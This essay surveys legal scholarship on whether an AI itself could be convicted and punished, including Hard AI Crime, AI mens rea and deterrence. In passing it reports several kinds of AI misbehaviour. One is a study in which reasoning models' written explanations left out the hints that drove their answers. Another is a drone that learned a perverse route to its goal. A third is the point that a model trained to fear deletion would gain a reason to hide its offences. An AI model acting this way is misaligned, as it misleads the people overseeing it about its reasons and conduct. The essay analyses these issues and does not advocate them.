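# Should an AI itself be punished? Abbott and Sarch, Ying Hu and their critics

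## The two articles and the crimes with no guilty human

Courts convict people of crimes and, in many countries, companies too. When a machine injures someone, prosecutors look for a human who is responsible, such as an owner who misused it or an engineer who ignored a known defect. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes this harder, because a system that learns from data can do things its makers neither intended nor foresaw. Suppose such a system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and nobody who built, owned or used it behaved badly enough to be convicted. Legal scholars disagree about what should happen then, and one proposal is to convict the AI itself.

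Two American law review articles took opposite sides on that proposal. In *Robot Criminals*, Ying Hu (2019) supported punishing a robot, provided it can make moral decisions, act on them and communicate its reasons. Hu argued that if such a robot falls below its society's minimum moral standards, convicting it would censure the wrong and ease the emotional harm to victims. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch (2019) argued that courts could punish an AI without breaking the basic principles of criminal law, and that this might do some good. But they opposed it because it would have significant drawbacks and require radical legal changes, while smaller reforms would bring substantially the same benefits.

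None of the three has since changed position. Writing alone, Abbott (2020) reached the same conclusion in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of *The Reasonable Robot*. Springer reissued the joint article as *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) in a collection on autonomous systems. Hu (2024) restated the case for conviction in *Robot Criminal Liability*, a chapter of Barfield, Weng and Pagallo's *Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*.

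The idea of punishing AI is older than either article. Gabriel Hallevy, whom Abbott and Sarch describe as perhaps its best-known defender, argued in 2010 that an offence is a set of external and internal requirements, and that any entity that meets them all may be guilty, whether human, company or machine. Hu finds this defence incomplete because it shows that robots could meet the elements of an offence but doesn't explain why anyone should convict them.

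### What makes a crime, and what justifies a punishment

Most crimes combine a wrongful act with a mental element, which lawyers call *mens rea*, or a guilty mind. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, grades the mental element in four steps. For a driver who hits a pedestrian they run as follows:

- Purpose: the driver steers at the pedestrian in order to hit him.
- Knowledge: the driver has some other aim, but is practically certain of hitting him.
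- Recklessness: the driver is aware of a substantial and unjustified risk of hitting him and drives on.
- Negligence: the driver is unaware of the risk, but a reasonable person would have seen it and taken care.

Negligence is the lowest level of fault in criminal law, and some theorists think even negligence is not enough to justify a conviction. With rare exceptions, the law treats harm that a person causes without negligence as an accident.

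Even when a defendant is guilty, punishment may not be right. Abbott and Sarch set three conditions for any punishment. First, it must do enough good, mainly by preventing harm, though giving offenders their due and publicly condemning the wrong may also count. Second, it must respect the limits set by desert and culpability. A state may not execute jaywalkers, even if the executions would save lives, and it may not punish anyone who lacks the capacity for culpability. Third, it must be better than the alternatives, such as civil lawsuits, regulation or doing nothing. They think punishment of an AI could meet the first two conditions, so their verdict depends on the third.

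### The Random Darknet Shopper

Abbott and Sarch open with a real case. In October 2014 the Swiss art duo !Mediengruppe Bitnik, Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, gave a program called Random Darknet Shopper $100 in bitcoin a week to spend on the darknet, the part of the internet where buyers and sellers stay anonymous. The program picked items at random from a black market, paid for them and had the sellers post them to a gallery in St. Gallen, where the artists displayed them. By January it had bought twelve items according to Kunsthaus Zürich's *Refuse to be Human*, or thirteen according to Vice, including a scan of a fake Hungarian passport and ten ecstasy pills.

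On 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed, the St. Gallen public prosecutor's office seized the work. Sophos' *Police seize robot and its shopping* (2015) quoted the office's stated purpose of destroying the drugs so that they would not endanger anyone. Three months later the prosecutor dropped the matter. According to the artists, the prosecutor reasoned that possessing the ecstasy had been a reasonable means of sparking public debate. The authorities tested the pills and destroyed them. According to the artists' statement in Dazed's *Police release MDMA buying online art bot without charge*, the authorities returned everything else, including the bot.

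This example is weaker than its fame suggests. Abbott and Sarch call the program an AI, but it chose at random and learned nothing. In Exposing the Invisible's *Anonymity*, Weisskopf said the duo was interested in systems that are "Not intelligent, but autonomous". There were also humans to charge. The artists spent those three months expecting a prosecution for drug possession. According to Vice, Weisskopf's answer was that they had never possessed the drugs. Abbott and Sarch add that under American law, whoever supplied the bitcoin or hosted the exhibition could also have faced charges. Anyone who sends a random buyer into a drug market can foresee that it may come back with drugs, whereas a case with no guilty human requires that nobody could foresee the crime.

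### Where the existing routes to a human run out

Abbott and Sarch themselves expect such cases to be rare. They think almost all AI crimes will be reducible, meaning that the law can trace the harm to some person's wrongdoing. Someone who throws a rock at a passer-by commits battery, and someone who uses an AI as a tool for theft likewise commits the theft.

Prosecutors might use the doctrine of innocent agency, as Hallevy suggested, when an AI looks too independent to be a mere tool. An adult who gets a five-year-old to deliver illegal drugs is guilty of the delivery, and a programmer who sets an AI to break the law could be guilty in the same way. The doctrine applies only if the adult or programmer intends the result or at least knows it will happen. A developer without that intent or knowledge may still be reckless or negligent. A developer who releases a system despite seeing a substantial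 and unjustified risk that it will kill someone could be charged with reckless homicide, and one who should have seen the risk but didn't could face a lesser homicide charge.

Prosecutors may be able to hold people responsible even for harm they could not have foreseen. Abbott and Sarch imagine hackers whose AI drains currency from a fund and also shuts down an electrical grid, which no reasonable person could have predicted. The hackers are guilty of theft or attempted theft. Courts can then use constructive liability, which allows conviction for a more serious crime and requires a guilty mind for the base offence but not for the further harm. In felony murder, the classic example, a burglar who enters a house to steal artwork, believing it is empty, may be guilty of murder if he startles the owner, who dies of a heart attack. Felony murder might cover deaths in the blackout but not property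 damage, so Abbott and Sarch suggest a new offence on the same pattern, "Causing Harm Through Criminal Uses of AI".

This argument is somewhat strained, because the theory they cite to justify constructive liability makes it fair when the base crime typically carries a risk of the same general kind of harm as the one that results. Burglary carries a risk of death, but it is harder to see why stealing currency typically carries a risk of a blackout. Still, the hackers set out to commit a crime, so the court has a guilty person to try.

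In Abbott and Sarch's central example, programmers build a "Harvard Automated Shopper" to buy class materials for incoming students. It trains on online discussions of student engineering projects and unforeseeably learns from them to buy radioactive material on the dark web and ship it to student housing, and students die. The programmers and Harvard, which buys and uses the system, have lawful aims and take reasonable care.

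None of the grounds for liability above applies to anyone in the example. Innocent agency requires someone who intended or foresaw the harm. Recklessness requires someone who was aware of the risk. Negligence requires a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, and the example stipulates that there was none. Constructive liability requires a base crime, and writing shopping software with due care is not a crime. Legislators could create an offence of building a system that foreseeably might do some kind of serious harm, even if nobody could foresee the particular harm. Abbott and Sarch reject this idea because every technology carries some risk of harm. They remark that most early developers of the internet would probably be guilty under such a law.

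Abbott and Sarch use the term Hard AI Crime for a case in which an AI does what would be a crime if a person did it, and no identifiable person is criminally culpable. The legal scholar Ryan Calo described the same gap as "a victim with no perpetrator" in the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Four questions Ryan Calo*.

In 2019 Abbott and Sarch were writing about narrow systems, such as a Go program that could not translate French, and they reported that expert opinion put general AI at least a couple of decades away. Generative models now draft legal briefs and write software, and agents built on them plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Anyone who deploys one of these systems knows that it may do something odd. It may therefore seem that the harm they cause is no longer unforeseeable, and that every developer is at least negligent when something goes wrong.

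American practice points the other way. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, reviews the precedents. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives knew of the design flaw and preferred to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming device and later pleaded guilty. In the guide's far more extreme example of a successful prosecution, a jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her two dogs killed a neighbour. There had been about thirty earlier incidents and repeated warnings. The guide concludes that a developer's general awareness of risk is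 unlikely to be enough. A prosecutor would probably need to show that the developer decided to ignore something like repeated, credible warnings of a specific and serious harm.

Charging a developer with helping someone else commit a crime is no easier, because aiding and abetting requires intending that the crime succeed. The operators of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, edited prostitution ads and coached advertisers on getting past moderation, and several went to prison or pleaded guilty.

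FedEx, by contrast, kept shipping for online pharmacies after official warnings, treating them like any other customer, and the Justice Department dropped its case four days into the trial. In August 2025 a senior department official said "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". So the gap is wider in practice than the Harvard example implies, because some harms that developers could foresee in general terms also go unpunished. It may narrow again, though, as Just Security expects the standard of reasonable precaution to rise as people understand the risks better.

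### Three kinds of irreducibility

Abbott and Sarch call an AI's harmful act irreducible when the law cannot, or should not, trace it back to the wrongdoing of particular humans. They distinguish three grounds for this. The first is enforcement problems, where somebody is guilty but the police cannot identify them, as with the anonymous author of a computer virus. Abbott and Sarch largely set these cases aside because they also arise without AI. The second is practical irreducibility, where no court could sensibly work out whose contribution caused the harm. For example, thousands of people may contribute to an open-source system, some of them long ago or far away, and the system may then learn from billions of data points. The third is legal irreducibility, which can hold even where a court could work out who contributed. Several people may each have been slightly careless, none of them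 enough to deserve a conviction, and their carelessness may combine to cause serious harm.

One of their own examples fits none of these descriptions well. Two expert programmers each write code for an autonomous vehicle. The two pieces interact in a way that neither programmer could reasonably have foreseen, and the car deliberately drives into people in striped shirts. Investigators could find both programmers and might well reconstruct the interaction, but they would find no carelessness, either here or in the case of the Harvard shopper. Hard AI Crime therefore includes both harms involving scattered small human faults and harms involving no human fault, and the second kind is much harder to tell apart from accidents.

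Hu (2018), in *Robot Criminal Liability Revisited*, reaches the gap through machines that make moral choices. She imagines a robot doctor that withholds resuscitation from a dying patient, against his wishes and his family's. It calculates that he has a 0.1% chance of living another week, in great pain, while his organs could save at least three people. In the version relevant here, many trainers teach a robot its moral norms, and it does something gravely wrong even though none of them is seriously at fault.

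Hu's argument depends less on crimes with no guilty human than Abbott and Sarch's does. Abbott and Sarch concentrate on those crimes because they provide the strongest argument for punishing an AI. Hu would convict the robot and also hold manufacturers, trainers and owners liable for their own crimes. Hu uses the possibility that no human is sufficiently at fault to answer the objection that convicting the robot is redundant when prosecutors could go after the people. Even if every case had a guilty human, censuring the wrong and comforting the victim would still be reasons to convict the robot.

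### Is there always a human to blame?

Sceptics can deny that the gap exists, using an argument familiar from debates about punishing companies. If poor safety procedures made an oil spill possible, one can blame the worker who carried out the checks, the people who designed the protocol, or the managers who pressed staff to cut corners. A sceptic with enough imagination can always find someone more remote to blame. With AI, the candidates are developers, owners and users, and if their faults account for all of the blame, none is left for the machine.

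Abbott and Sarch think the objection has less force against AI than against companies, since a company is made up of its people and an AI is not made up of its developers. Their main reply is that tracing the harm to guilty people would require the criminal law to reach too far. By culpability they mean legal culpability, which is conduct that shows insufficient regard for interests the law protects, whatever the person's private motives or moral standing. A moral critic may blame a developer for every lapse of attention, misjudged priority and failure to question groupthink. To treat all of these as criminal guilt, legislators would have to make them offences and let the police investigate them. Any harm involving an AI would then allow the police to search a developer's internal affairs for somebody's tiny mistake. Abbott and Sarch think this would threaten personal autonomy and freedom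 of expression and association, and would invite abuse of process. They conclude that a well-designed criminal law will leave "culpability deficits", harms for which the combined guilt of individuals falls short of the gravity of the result.

This is a convincing argument against hunting for culprits, but it is less clear that a deficit needs filling. Abbott and Sarch say that such deficits create a genuine need for a separate idea of corporate guilt, and they extend the reasoning to AI. But a legislature that declines to criminalise small lapses could just as well treat the resulting harm as a matter for compensation. Abbott and Sarch raise much the same doubt in a footnote on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who defend the idea of responsibility deficits in groups. They suggest that if the individuals have good excuses, perhaps there is simply less blame to assign. In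 reply, they claim only that reducibility is no categorical bar to punishing an AI. For there to be a crime, the machine would still have to bear some culpability, and if it bears none, the deaths of the students in the Harvard example were an accident.

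## Whether an AI can have a guilty mind

The "Eligibility Challenge" is Abbott and Sarch's term for the objection that an AI, like any inanimate object, is not the kind of thing criminal law can address. They distinguish a narrow form of the objection from a broad one.

The narrow form is that most offences require a mental element, so if an AI has no mental states, it can never fit their definitions. A court that convicted it anyway would breach the principle of legality, which forbids a conviction unless the prosecution proves every element of the offence. The broad form is that criminal law exists to condemn culpable wrongdoing, and it exempts those who cannot weigh reasons for and against an act, such as infants and the insane. If an AI cannot weigh reasons either, it should be exempt too, even if legislators removed the mental element from every offence.

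Neither form includes the claim that convicting an AI would be unfair to it. Abbott and Sarch think AIs have no consciousness or well-being, so they see no reason why the rule against undeserved punishment should protect AIs.

### Borrowing a mind, or doing without one

Companies have no minds either, but American courts convict them under the doctrine of respondeat superior. Courts impute an employee's act and mental state to the company if the employee was acting within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Abbott and Sarch suggest that a court could likewise impute the mental state of a developer, owner or user to an AI.

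This works best when a developer intended the harm, but then prosecutors can charge the developer. In a Hard AI Crime there is no guilty human, and so no guilty mind to borrow. Abbott and Sarch also consider a looser kind of borrowing, modelled on the "collective knowledge" doctrine. Under that doctrine, when a company culpably obstructs the flow of information among its staff, a court may treat it as if it knew what it had kept itself from learning. By analogy, if developers tested an AI recklessly and it then hurt someone, a court could treat the AI as reckless. But this also requires a developer to be at fault, and the programmers of the Harvard shopper took reasonable care.

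Legislators could instead create strict liability offences for AI, which would require no proof of a guilty mind or carelessness. The legal philosopher Antony Duff objects to strict criminal liability for people because it brands the innocent as wrongdoers. Abbott and Sarch think this objection is weaker for AI because an AI has no obvious claim to be spared undeserved blame.

Even a strict liability offence requires a voluntary act. The Model Penal Code excludes reflexes, convulsions and movements during sleep. On one common account, only bodily movements guided by conscious mental representations count, so nothing an AI does would be voluntary. German theorists have a similar dispute about what an act is. In *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016) contrast a "thin" definition, under which any movement is an act unless another agent has conclusively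 determined it, with a "thick" one, under which the actor must also set its own goals. A self-driving car that decides not to stop at a junction may act in the thin sense, but not in the thick sense, because somebody else chose the destination.

Abbott and Sarch see two ways around the guilty-mind requirement. A statute could abolish it for AI defendants, or it could give AIs a legal duty to avoid certain harms. Criminal law punishes a failure to act when the law imposes a duty, so an AI that caused one of those harms would be guilty of an omission. The second approach is ingenious, but it seems to relabel acts as omissions. A car that runs someone over has done something, and the same reasoning could turn a sleepwalker's blow into a failure to keep still.

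Strict liability also fails to answer the broad form of the challenge, because it relieves the prosecution of proving a mental state without showing that the AI is capable of culpability. Abbott and Sarch concede that such convictions might dilute the public meaning of criminal law, and with it the condemnation that was supposed to make convicting an AI worthwhile.

### Reading purpose and knowledge from behaviour

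Abbott and Sarch's remaining answer, which they call the most speculative, is to look for a guilty mind in the AI itself. This would require a general account of what would make an AI culpable, and rules for deciding when an AI had a particular mental state.

Abbott and Sarch base their general account on legal culpability, which means showing insufficient regard for protected interests. The test is whether someone's conduct is consistent with giving other people's interests proper weight, so a driver who keeps to the speed limit only for fear of a fine has done all that the law requires. A company fails the test if it learns through its employees that waste from its factory is seeping into a town's drinking water and carries on as before. Abbott and Sarch argue that an AI could fail in the same way if its makers built it to take account of human interests and legal requirements and it then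 behaved in a way inconsistent with doing so.

Taken alone, this would treat far too many malfunctions as crimes. A car with a faulty sensor that drives into a child also behaves inconsistently with proper regard for the child. Gless and her co-authors mention a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that sucked up the hair of a woman napping on the floor, apparently because it mistook her hair for dust. Nobody would call that an assault. The rules about particular mental states therefore have to separate crimes from malfunctions.

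To define purpose, Abbott and Sarch use the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention. A driver who intends to hit a pedestrian watches whether he is on course to succeed and corrects as needed, steering left if the pedestrian steps left, whereas a driver who merely foresees the collision doesn't steer to follow the pedestrian. A court could ask whether an autonomous car was monitoring its surroundings for ways to make the collision more likely and was disposed to adjust its driving accordingly, either for the sake of the collision or as a means to something else. If so, it plausibly had the purpose of hitting the pedestrian. The test correctly implies that the vacuum cleaner had no purpose of harming a person, since it would have followed the hair as it follows any dust, whether or not a person was attached.

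Bratman's test is easy to pass. A thermostat adjusts the heating to make a certain temperature more likely, and a homing missile follows its target. So purpose in this sense isn't enough to make a machine culpable. The machine must also be able to take account of the legal reasons against what it is doing, and this requirement is the main difficulty.

Abbott and Sarch treat knowledge as a set of dispositions. An AI might count as knowing a fact if it says, when asked, that the fact is practically certain, acts as if it were, and revises its plans when it learns otherwise. The AI must have enough of these dispositions, but no single one is essential. For recklessness, the dispositions would be the same, except that the AI would treat the fact as moderately likely instead of practically certain. Juries already infer human mental states from conduct. Abbott and Sarch think experts might need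 only to explain in broad terms how a given type of system produces its behaviour, though the proof could be expensive.

Abbott and Sarch raise a harder case in a footnote. An autonomous car's main goal is reliable driving, and its other measures of reliability improve when fewer objects cast shadows on the street. Because pedestrians cast shadows, the car drives in a way that makes hitting them more likely. Abbott and Sarch don't claim to settle whether the car hits them purposely or only knowingly, but they suspect it does so purposely. Someone who kills a relative to inherit money kills purposely, even though the death is only a means to the money. Hitting pedestrians is likewise the car's means of getting rid of shadows.

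One might reply that the car is following shadows, not people, because it would stop steering towards a pedestrian who walked into the shade of a building. But the heir would also lose interest if the relative changed the will, and the killing is still purposeful.

The computer scientist Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues have since proposed a formal definition of intention for AI systems in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose another vehicle was certain to hit the pedestrian. The shadow-reducing car would then gain nothing by swerving at him, so on this definition it intends to hit him. A car that mounts the pavement to save time would still mount it, so the collision is a side effect that the car at most knew about. The definition supports Abbott and Sarch's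 guess about the shadow-reducing car, but it doesn't settle whether the car can appropriately be blamed.

### Hu's smart robots

Hu requires more of the machine and makes stronger claims about it. Hu's "smart robot" must meet three conditions: it has algorithms that can make nontrivial moral decisions, it can communicate those decisions to humans, and its owners let it act without immediate human supervision. Hu defines a moral decision as a choice between courses of action that ordinary members of society might consider right or wrong. The algorithms may follow strict rules, apply guiding principles or, like those of Hu's robot doctor, weigh competing interests.

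An obvious objection is that a robot has no intentions. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that an action is intentional when the agent's own beliefs and desires explain it. John Searle argued that a computer program only manipulates symbols without understanding them, which would leave it with no beliefs or desires to explain its actions.

Hu replies that a smart robot can act intentionally in the way a corporation can. The philosopher Peter French had argued that a company has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules that determine which decisions count as the company's. When a board follows those rules, the company acts for a reason of its own, whatever the directors' private motives. Hu considers a robot's moral algorithms functionally similar to such a structure, and concludes that a robot acting in accordance with them acts for its own reasons. This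 deals with Davidson better than with Searle, because Searle questions whether anything in the machine understands at all, whereas a company's decisions pass through people who understand what they are deciding.

Another objection is that a robot never knows that anything is wrong, which can be grounds for an insanity defence. Under the M'Naghten rules, which English judges laid down in 1843, defendants have a defence if a disease of the mind kept them from knowing what they were doing or that it was wrong. But a robot that meets Hu's conditions can choose between actions that people regard as right and wrong, and can explain its choice. English courts also interpret "wrong" in these rules as "against the law", and a machine can report what the law forbids and act on that information. It may have no sense of why the wrong matters, but the same may be true of psychopaths, and courts convict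 them.

The objection from autonomy is that a robot only carries out what humans put into it. List and Pettit's work on group agency suggests a reply, because it shows how a group can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. For example, three trainers might teach the robot doctor. P is the claim that a certain patient has almost no chance of surviving. Q is the claim that a doctor may let such a patient die against his wishes to save others.

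| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trainer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Trainer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Only one of the three trainers believes "P and Q", so they would reject it in a direct vote. But if they vote on P and on Q separately and the robot draws the conclusion, it will affirm "P and Q". The robot's decision to let the patient die is then not simply the trainers' own. A robot that learns from thousands of people could reach conclusions much further from what any of them thinks.

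The table shows that a system can reach a verdict that most of the people behind it don't share. This doesn't establish that the system deserves blame for the verdict, since a badly designed voting procedure can produce the same result and nobody blames the procedure.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject the comparison with companies altogether. A company can act only through people. If those people are to blame for what it did, Bhargava and Velasquez think the company has an excuse because it could not have refused, like someone whose brain an evil neuroscientist has tampered with. If none of them is to blame, it still doesn't follow that the company is. They imagine a Mafia boss who is planning to murder a rival at a wedding. The toddler in his arms, playing with a gun the child thinks is a toy, shoots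 the rival dead. The boss intended the death, but his intention didn't cause it. They argue that defenders of corporate blame have not explained how a company's own attitudes cause what its members do.

An AI doesn't have this problem, because it isn't made up of its programmers and need not act through them. Bhargava and Velasquez conclude that anyone who wants to hold an AI responsible would do better to argue for that directly than by analogy with companies. That seems right, and it weakens Hu's reply about intention more than it weakens Abbott and Sarch's argument. Abbott and Sarch also appeal to companies, but mainly as a legal precedent, and Bhargava and Velasquez accept that corporate personhood may be a sufficient precedent for giving legal personhood to other non-humans.

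### Moral agency and legal culpability

The two articles differ mainly on this question. Hu argues that if we adopt a less human-centred account of moral agency, smart robots can plausibly count as moral agents, meaning that their acts can be morally wrong and they can properly be blamed for them. Abbott and Sarch claim only that the law could treat an AI as legally culpable, which they regard as a less demanding standard.

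The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it has a drawback. Abbott and Sarch give good reasons why criminal law should not probe private motives: people need clear rules, and the state should stay out of their inner lives. These reasons apply to defendants who have inner lives. It is less clear that they justify condemning an AI, which on Abbott and Sarch's own view has none. The law presumes that a human's crime reveals a bad attitude, but an AI may have no attitude to reveal, and "insufficient regard" may just be a name for its harmful behaviour.

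Gless and colleagues make this point from German law, whose constitution, according to the courts, guarantees that the state punishes only the blameworthy. In 1952 the Federal Court of Justice reasoned that we may blame adults for choosing wrong because they are capable of free and responsible moral self-determination, and so can choose right. Gless and her co-authors think that robots fail this test. A robot of 2016 could learn and could surprise its makers, but it had no conscience, did not reflect on whether its actions were good or bad, and could not understand itself as having a past and a future. Like a young child, it could be restrained if dangerous, but there was little sense in reproaching it. They thought that attributing guilt would "no longer be out of the question" if engineers gave robots a system of merits and demerits for evaluating their own decisions.

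Simmler and Markwalder (2018), in *Guilty Robots?*, reply that courts have never verified free will in humans either. In their view, people attribute free will and responsibility to one another for a purpose. A crime shakes the expectation that others will obey the law, and punishment restores it. On this account, criminal law treats someone as a person if others hold normative expectations of them, which they can then disappoint. Companies have acquired that standing in most Western countries, but robots had not when they wrote, and they said that at the current state of technology "we would certainly not declare a robot guilty". They did see hints of change, such as an experiment in which people avoided lying to a humanoid robot so they wouldn't hurt its feelings.

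This account is persuasive as an explanation of how guilty robots might come about, but weaker as a justification, because an expressive face can be enough for people to attribute feelings and choices to a machine. The functional view doesn't automatically mean that robots can be guilty either. Gless and her co-authors discuss German theorists who hold a version of this view. As they read these theorists, only someone capable of self-reflection can call a norm into question, so a robot's misbehaviour would threaten the law no more than a toddler's would.

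Tatjana Hörnle, a German criminal law scholar, takes a position between these camps. In *The Challenges of Human–Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* (2024), she calls the appeal to traditional doctrine "at best a weak argument", since doctrine has adapted before. She suggests that it might be enough for a robot to understand what the people around it call right and wrong, and why, and to adapt its behaviour. These abilities would set it apart from animals, young children and people with severe mental illness. It would not need to feel remorse or share an emotional understanding of what it is like to be hurt.

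### How AI agents of 2025 and 2026 fare

In 2019 Hu wrote about "a type of robot that is likely to emerge in the future". Much of what Hu described now exists, mostly as software. Language models decide whether to help with requests that ordinary people might think wrong, and they explain their decisions in fluent prose. Agents built on them act for long stretches without anyone watching. According to Gervais and Nay in *The Phantom Agent*, several American states allow an AI to operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight.

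These agents also do well on Bratman's test. Gervais and Nay report evidence from one experiment that agents hold to a goal through a cascade of failures, and from another that they devise negotiating strategies nobody programmed. Persisting with a goal when the first attempts fail is close to what Bratman meant by guiding one's conduct towards an outcome.

Gervais and Nay regard legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility, not a description of inner states. A court may therefore treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose while denying that the AI is a legal person. Gervais and Nay would attribute the conduct to the humans or companies behind the AI, and they do not conclude that anyone should prosecute the AI itself. Such attribution is familiar in contract law, where a firm that deploys an automated purchasing system is bound by what the system buys. It is harder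 to accept in criminal law, because if the machine had the intention and its owner was careful, attributing that intention to the owner would mean punishing someone who did nothing wrong.

The case for a guilty mind in current systems is weakest on explanation. Hu's argument depends on robots that can communicate the reasons behind their moral decisions, and a model may give reasons that are not the ones it acted on. Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and humans also rationalise, but if a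 conviction is supposed to censure a robot for its reasons, it matters a good deal whether the court has the real ones. The gap also complicates Abbott and Sarch's account of knowledge, since a model may act on a fact that it denies when asked, and so have only some of the relevant dispositions.

Abbott and Sarch's tests are based on behaviour, so they don't require the AI to explain itself honestly. Investigators could rerun a copy of the shadow-reducing car's software with one thing changed, say a pedestrian standing in the shade, and see whether it still swerves, something they couldn't do with a human defendant. But someone would need to have kept the exact version of the system and the data it was working from, which Abbott and Sarch warned may not be feasible.

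## What punishing an AI would achieve

A court that found an AI guilty could order somebody to delete, restrict or reprogram it. One objection is that none of this would be punishment, because punishment is supposed to be unpleasant and nothing is unpleasant for a machine without feelings.

Abbott and Sarch take their definition of punishment from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. On his account, punishment meets five conditions:

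- It involves pain or other consequences that people normally consider unpleasant.
- It responds to an offence against legal rules.
- It falls on an actual or supposed offender, for that offence.
- Human beings other than the offender administer it intentionally.
- The authority that imposes it belongs to the legal system whose rules the offender broke.

This excludes many things that people loosely call punishment. A state that detains a mentally ill person as a danger to others isn't punishing anyone. The Swiss prosecutor who seized Random Darknet Shopper wasn't punishing it either, since no court had convicted it of anything.

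The objection concerns the first condition. Abbott and Sarch reply that the consequences need only be *normally* unpleasant. The Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik wanted to be convicted and imprisoned because he thought it would further his political agenda, and his imprisonment is still punishment. But this comparison is weak, because prison is normally unpleasant only in the sense that nearly all humans dislike it, and Breivik is an exception. If no AI dislikes deletion, then deletion is not normally unpleasant for AIs.

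Abbott and Sarch also suggest that punishment may only need to set back the offender's interests, whether or not the offender feels it. The philosopher Philippa Foot held that a living thing can flourish or be defective, depending on how well it performs the functions of its form of life. Drought is bad for a tree in this sense, although the tree feels nothing. An AI has functions too, and deletion stops it from performing them. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg denied that trees have interests of their own, because he thought interests consist of desires and aims, which require at least rudimentary cognition. Abbott and Sarch offer Foot's view only as one possible way to make sense of punishing an AI, and don't choose between it and Feinberg's.

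Foot's view fits AI less well than it fits trees. Foot thought we could evaluate a plant by what it needs to develop, maintain itself and reproduce, without reference to our own wants. But a shopping program's functions are whatever its makers wanted from it, and if that is enough to give it interests, then scrapping a dishwasher sets back the dishwasher's interests too. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Abbott and Sarch's claim that AIs have no interests, which is why they think undeserved punishment would do an AI no injustice. They could answer that an AI has interests in a sense strong enough for punishment to make sense, but too weak for it to be unfair. But then it is unclear why anyone should care about setting those interests back.

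Their better reply is to separate the conviction from the sentence. To convict an AI, a court might only need to find that it broke a prohibition in a way the law can sensibly treat as culpable. The conviction could stand even if punishing the AI made no sense, and a human who had agreed to answer for the AI might receive the sentence instead. As a last resort, they argue that calling an AI's sentence punishment might have good consequences even if the idea of punishing an AI is confused.

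Convicting a robot without any further penalty would achieve much of what Hu wants, since Hu's main argument is about the effect of labelling a robot a criminal. It would contribute less to deterrence, which depends on what happens after the verdict.

### Deterring the machine and the people around it

Specific deterrence discourages an offender from offending again, while general deterrence discourages others. Peter Asaro, a professor of media studies, argued in 2012 that deterrence makes no sense for robots. One driver's prison sentence deters another only if the second driver sees that what he is tempted to do resembles what the first did. Asaro thought that punishment could not deter anyone who was unable to recognize such similarities.

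Abbott and Sarch conceded in 2019 that AIs were probably unresponsive to punishment, though engineers could in theory build one that responded. But an engineer who can make a robot avoid crime for fear of punishment could simply program it to avoid crime. Abbott and Sarch make roughly this point in a footnote, and Hu doesn't base the case for conviction on deterring the robot.

That reasoning was more convincing when programmers wrote a robot's rules by hand. Even then, it worked better for simple rules than for standards. Abbott and Sarch note that programming a car never to run a red light is fairly easy, but programming it to run one only in emergencies is much harder. Developers train current language models on text and feedback, and cannot just add a line of code that forbids crime. These models have also learned a great deal of law. Given a report of another system's conviction, a model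 could probably explain how its own situation was similar, an ability Asaro thought robots lacked.

Lemley and Casey (2019) point out in *Remedies for Robots* that sanctions deter a robot only if its algorithm gives them negative weight. To deter a model with the threat of deletion, developers would have to train it to avoid deletion, which would also give it a reason to hide its offences.

A system can also learn the wrong lesson from training. Lemley and Casey describe engineers who were training a drone to fly towards the centre of a circle. Whenever the drone left the circle, the engineers switched it off and carried it back inside. The drone learned that once it was far enough from the centre, the best way to reach it was to leave the circle. So even with trained systems, it seems wiser to train a system against the harmful conduct itself than to train it to fear punishment.

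Abbott and Sarch's main answer to Asaro is that punishing an AI can deter people. If a court has a profitable AI destroyed, its developers, owners or users lose the income, and others in their position have a reason to avoid creating systems that do serious harm. Jeremy Bentham thought it pointless to punish children and the insane because threats do not influence them, and Hart similarly replied that punishing them might still make other people more law-abiding. Punishing the insane for this reason would be unjust to them, but Abbott and Sarch see no comparable injustice to an AI.

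Lemley and Casey call the most drastic measure the "robot death penalty", which means destroying all copies of the code, since any other robot running it would presumably behave the same way. They think courts should rarely order this, because a self-taught system's harmful behavior may be hard to separate from its useful behavior, and deletion removes both. They would reserve it for systems that clearly do more harm than good and that nobody can fix by milder means. These are safety reasons, and they apply equally to a dangerous machine that no court has convicted. Lemley and Casey discuss the measure as a civil remedy and note that companies already shut down misbehaving systems themselves, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay.

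It is also unclear how the threat would change people's behavior in a Hard AI Crime. The programmers of the Harvard shopper took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the deaths. For fear of losing their system, they might test it more than the law requires or not release it. A legislature might want that, but it could get much the same result by making developers pay for any harm regardless of fault.

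If the aim of punishing an AI is to deter developers, a court does not need to look for a guilty mind in the AI. Abbott and Sarch imagine one car whose code amounts to a rule to run over anyone who makes a rude gesture at it, and another whose inscrutable learned software produces the same behaviour. They doubt that punishing one car but not the other would have any deterrent benefit.

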